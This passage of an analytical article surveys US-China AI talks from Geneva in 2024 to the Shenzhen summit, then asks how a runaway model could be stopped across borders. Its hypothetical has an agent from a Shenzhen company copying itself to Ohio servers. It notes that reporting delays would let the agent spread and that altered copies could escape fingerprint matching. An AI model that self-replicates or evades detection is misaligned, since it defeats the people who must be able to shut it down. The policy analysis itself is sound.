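Beijing was responding to a company's proposal, not turning down an offer from Washington. The US government had not offered to slow down. Trump called fears of extinction from AI a "hoax" that month, and told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control the technology.

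Amodei had also given Beijing reasons for suspicion. He wanted to keep democracies' lead over autocracies "as large as possible" and supported export controls on advanced chips. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, said China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause that American companies had designed, because it sees AI as core to its sovereignty.

The design of a slowdown matters a lot to the country that is behind. Suppose the best Chinese models are six months behind the best American ones. If both countries stopped development today for a year, China would stay behind for that year, and Chen's worry about American hacking tools would remain. If they instead agreed on a limit to how capable models could be, Chinese developers could catch up to that limit. Beijing might find this easier to accept, but American companies would have to give up their lead.

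Wagner's comparison suggests that one can reject Amodei's plan without rejecting his concerns. China wants to manage the risks while its companies catch up, which will be difficult if the risks grow with the models' abilities.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

China and the United States first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November in Lima, Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed that humans must control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society described this in mid-2026 as the only concrete AI understanding between the two countries. The Geneva channel did not continue under the next US administration, mainly because, according to Asia Society, the people who ran it lacked technical expertise and authority.

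*The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi discussed AI guardrails again in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing. China announced a new AI dialogue as a formal result of the summit, but the United States initially issued no matching statement.

That dialogue began in September, around Xi's visit to Washington. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that the countries notify each other about AI incidents that affect national security. On 24 September, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Hours later, Xi said beside him that AI must always be under human control. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) described this as the first time the two leaders had jointly addressed warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

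The governments then announced a regular dialogue and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. Their announcements, both quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the American one refers to "super intelligence", or SI, Trump's preferred term for all AI. The Chinese one uses "AI", although the White House said the leaders had agreed to use the new term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

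China called its dialogue with the US an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026). In China's account of the September summit, Xi spoke of jointly preventing the misuse and abuse of AI (Stan, *‘Always under human control’*, 2026). Cooperation against misuse and abuse wouldn't necessarily cover a model that misbehaves on its own.

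Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement on minimum guardrails but doesn't say what they are. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions no guardrails. In its one sentence on AI, Xi calls for the two countries to coordinate on safety risks and keep AI under human control. Trump warned at the same talks that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

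Bessent gave the most specific account after returning to Washington, saying the leaders had agreed that AI should not launch major military operations without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Xinhua's account doesn't mention this agreement, and neither government has explained how it would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). "Involvement" could mean that an officer examines every target or has ten seconds to approve a plan the AI has prepared.

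The agreement also covers only military decisions. It wouldn't apply if a commercial agent escaped from a laboratory.

Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. It is unclear whether AI safety will be on the agenda, or whether the AI dialogue session planned for November took place.

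### Stopping a model across borders

Suppose a company in Shenzhen discovers that one of its agents has copied itself to rented servers in Ohio. The company can shut down its own servers, but it needs someone in the United States to stop the copies. It reports the incident to the Chinese authorities, who contact Washington. American officials then have to decide whether the warning is credible, find the cloud provider and get it to disconnect the customer. Finally, someone has to confirm that the copies have stopped.

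**Notification.** The new channel could carry the warning, but the two governments haven't published its contact points, deadlines or rules on which incidents to report. Under China's domestic reporting rules, the national CAC might not hear from an ordinary company for five hours, during which the agent could make many more copies of itself. The channel also depends on someone answering, and Beijing declined a Pentagon call on a crisis line during the 2023 spy-balloon crisis, as Thorbecke points out.

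The governments would need to agree on what counts as an incident and when it is serious enough to justify a shutdown. China's term for loss of control covers both a shopping agent that doesn't follow instructions and an AI that threatens humanity. American officials might stop paying attention if China reported every minor case, but a warning might come too late if it reported only threats to humanity.

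Under the June 2026 executive order, US officials will use a classified benchmark to decide which models have dangerous hacking abilities. They can hardly adopt it as a common standard with China if they can't show China what it contains.

The two governments have also used a shared term to mean different things before, when both described their relationship as one of "strategic stability" at the Beijing summit in May, according to Liu in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*. The ambiguity was useful to both sides at the summit, but in an emergency, similar ambiguity could lead one side to expect a shutdown while the other thought it had only promised to investigate.

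American officials would need evidence that the agent was in Ohio, because a false request could lead them to disconnect a legitimate business. The company could send a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the model's file. The cloud provider could then search for matching files without receiving the model. But changing even one parameter would change the fingerprint, so this method could miss an altered copy.

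China would then want proof that the copies had stopped. The cloud provider's records might show this, but an American company would probably be reluctant to give them to a Chinese regulator. Both governments might accept a report from a neutral technical body, but they haven't announced plans for one.

| Requirement | What exists | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | An agreement to set up an incident channel | Published contacts, deadlines and reporting thresholds |
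| Shared definitions | General statements about human control; understandings on nuclear and other military decisions | A common meaning of "incident" or "loss of control", and criteria for a shutdown |
| Verification | No public arrangement | A way to confirm both the danger and the shutdown |
| Authority to act | Each country's own laws | A commitment to act on the other's request |

Even if the two countries agreed on all four, they would need another government's help to stop copies on its territory. At the Security Council in September, Amodei proposed starting with narrow promises that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then develop ways to verify each other's commitments, and finally a global alert system. This order makes sense because governments could practise verification on an easier problem first, but they might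 need the alert system before finishing the earlier steps.

Asia Society expects the US–China process to take at least one to two years and to address cyberattacks and the misuse of biology first. The talks cover loss of control only in its most optimistic scenario. One obstacle is that the officials leading the talks don't control the agencies that would have to act. Bessent's Treasury has little experience with AI and few staff working on it, while China's commerce and foreign ministries can't give orders to its security services or military.

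Thorbecke suggests that companies and researchers should also exchange information directly. In the Ohio case, an engineer in Shenzhen could call the cloud provider's security team within minutes and explain what to look for. The provider would still have to trust a stranger at a Chinese company, and few people could vouch for that person. According to Asia Society, American officials have not yet engaged seriously with China's AI safety researchers, even at international conferences that both attended.
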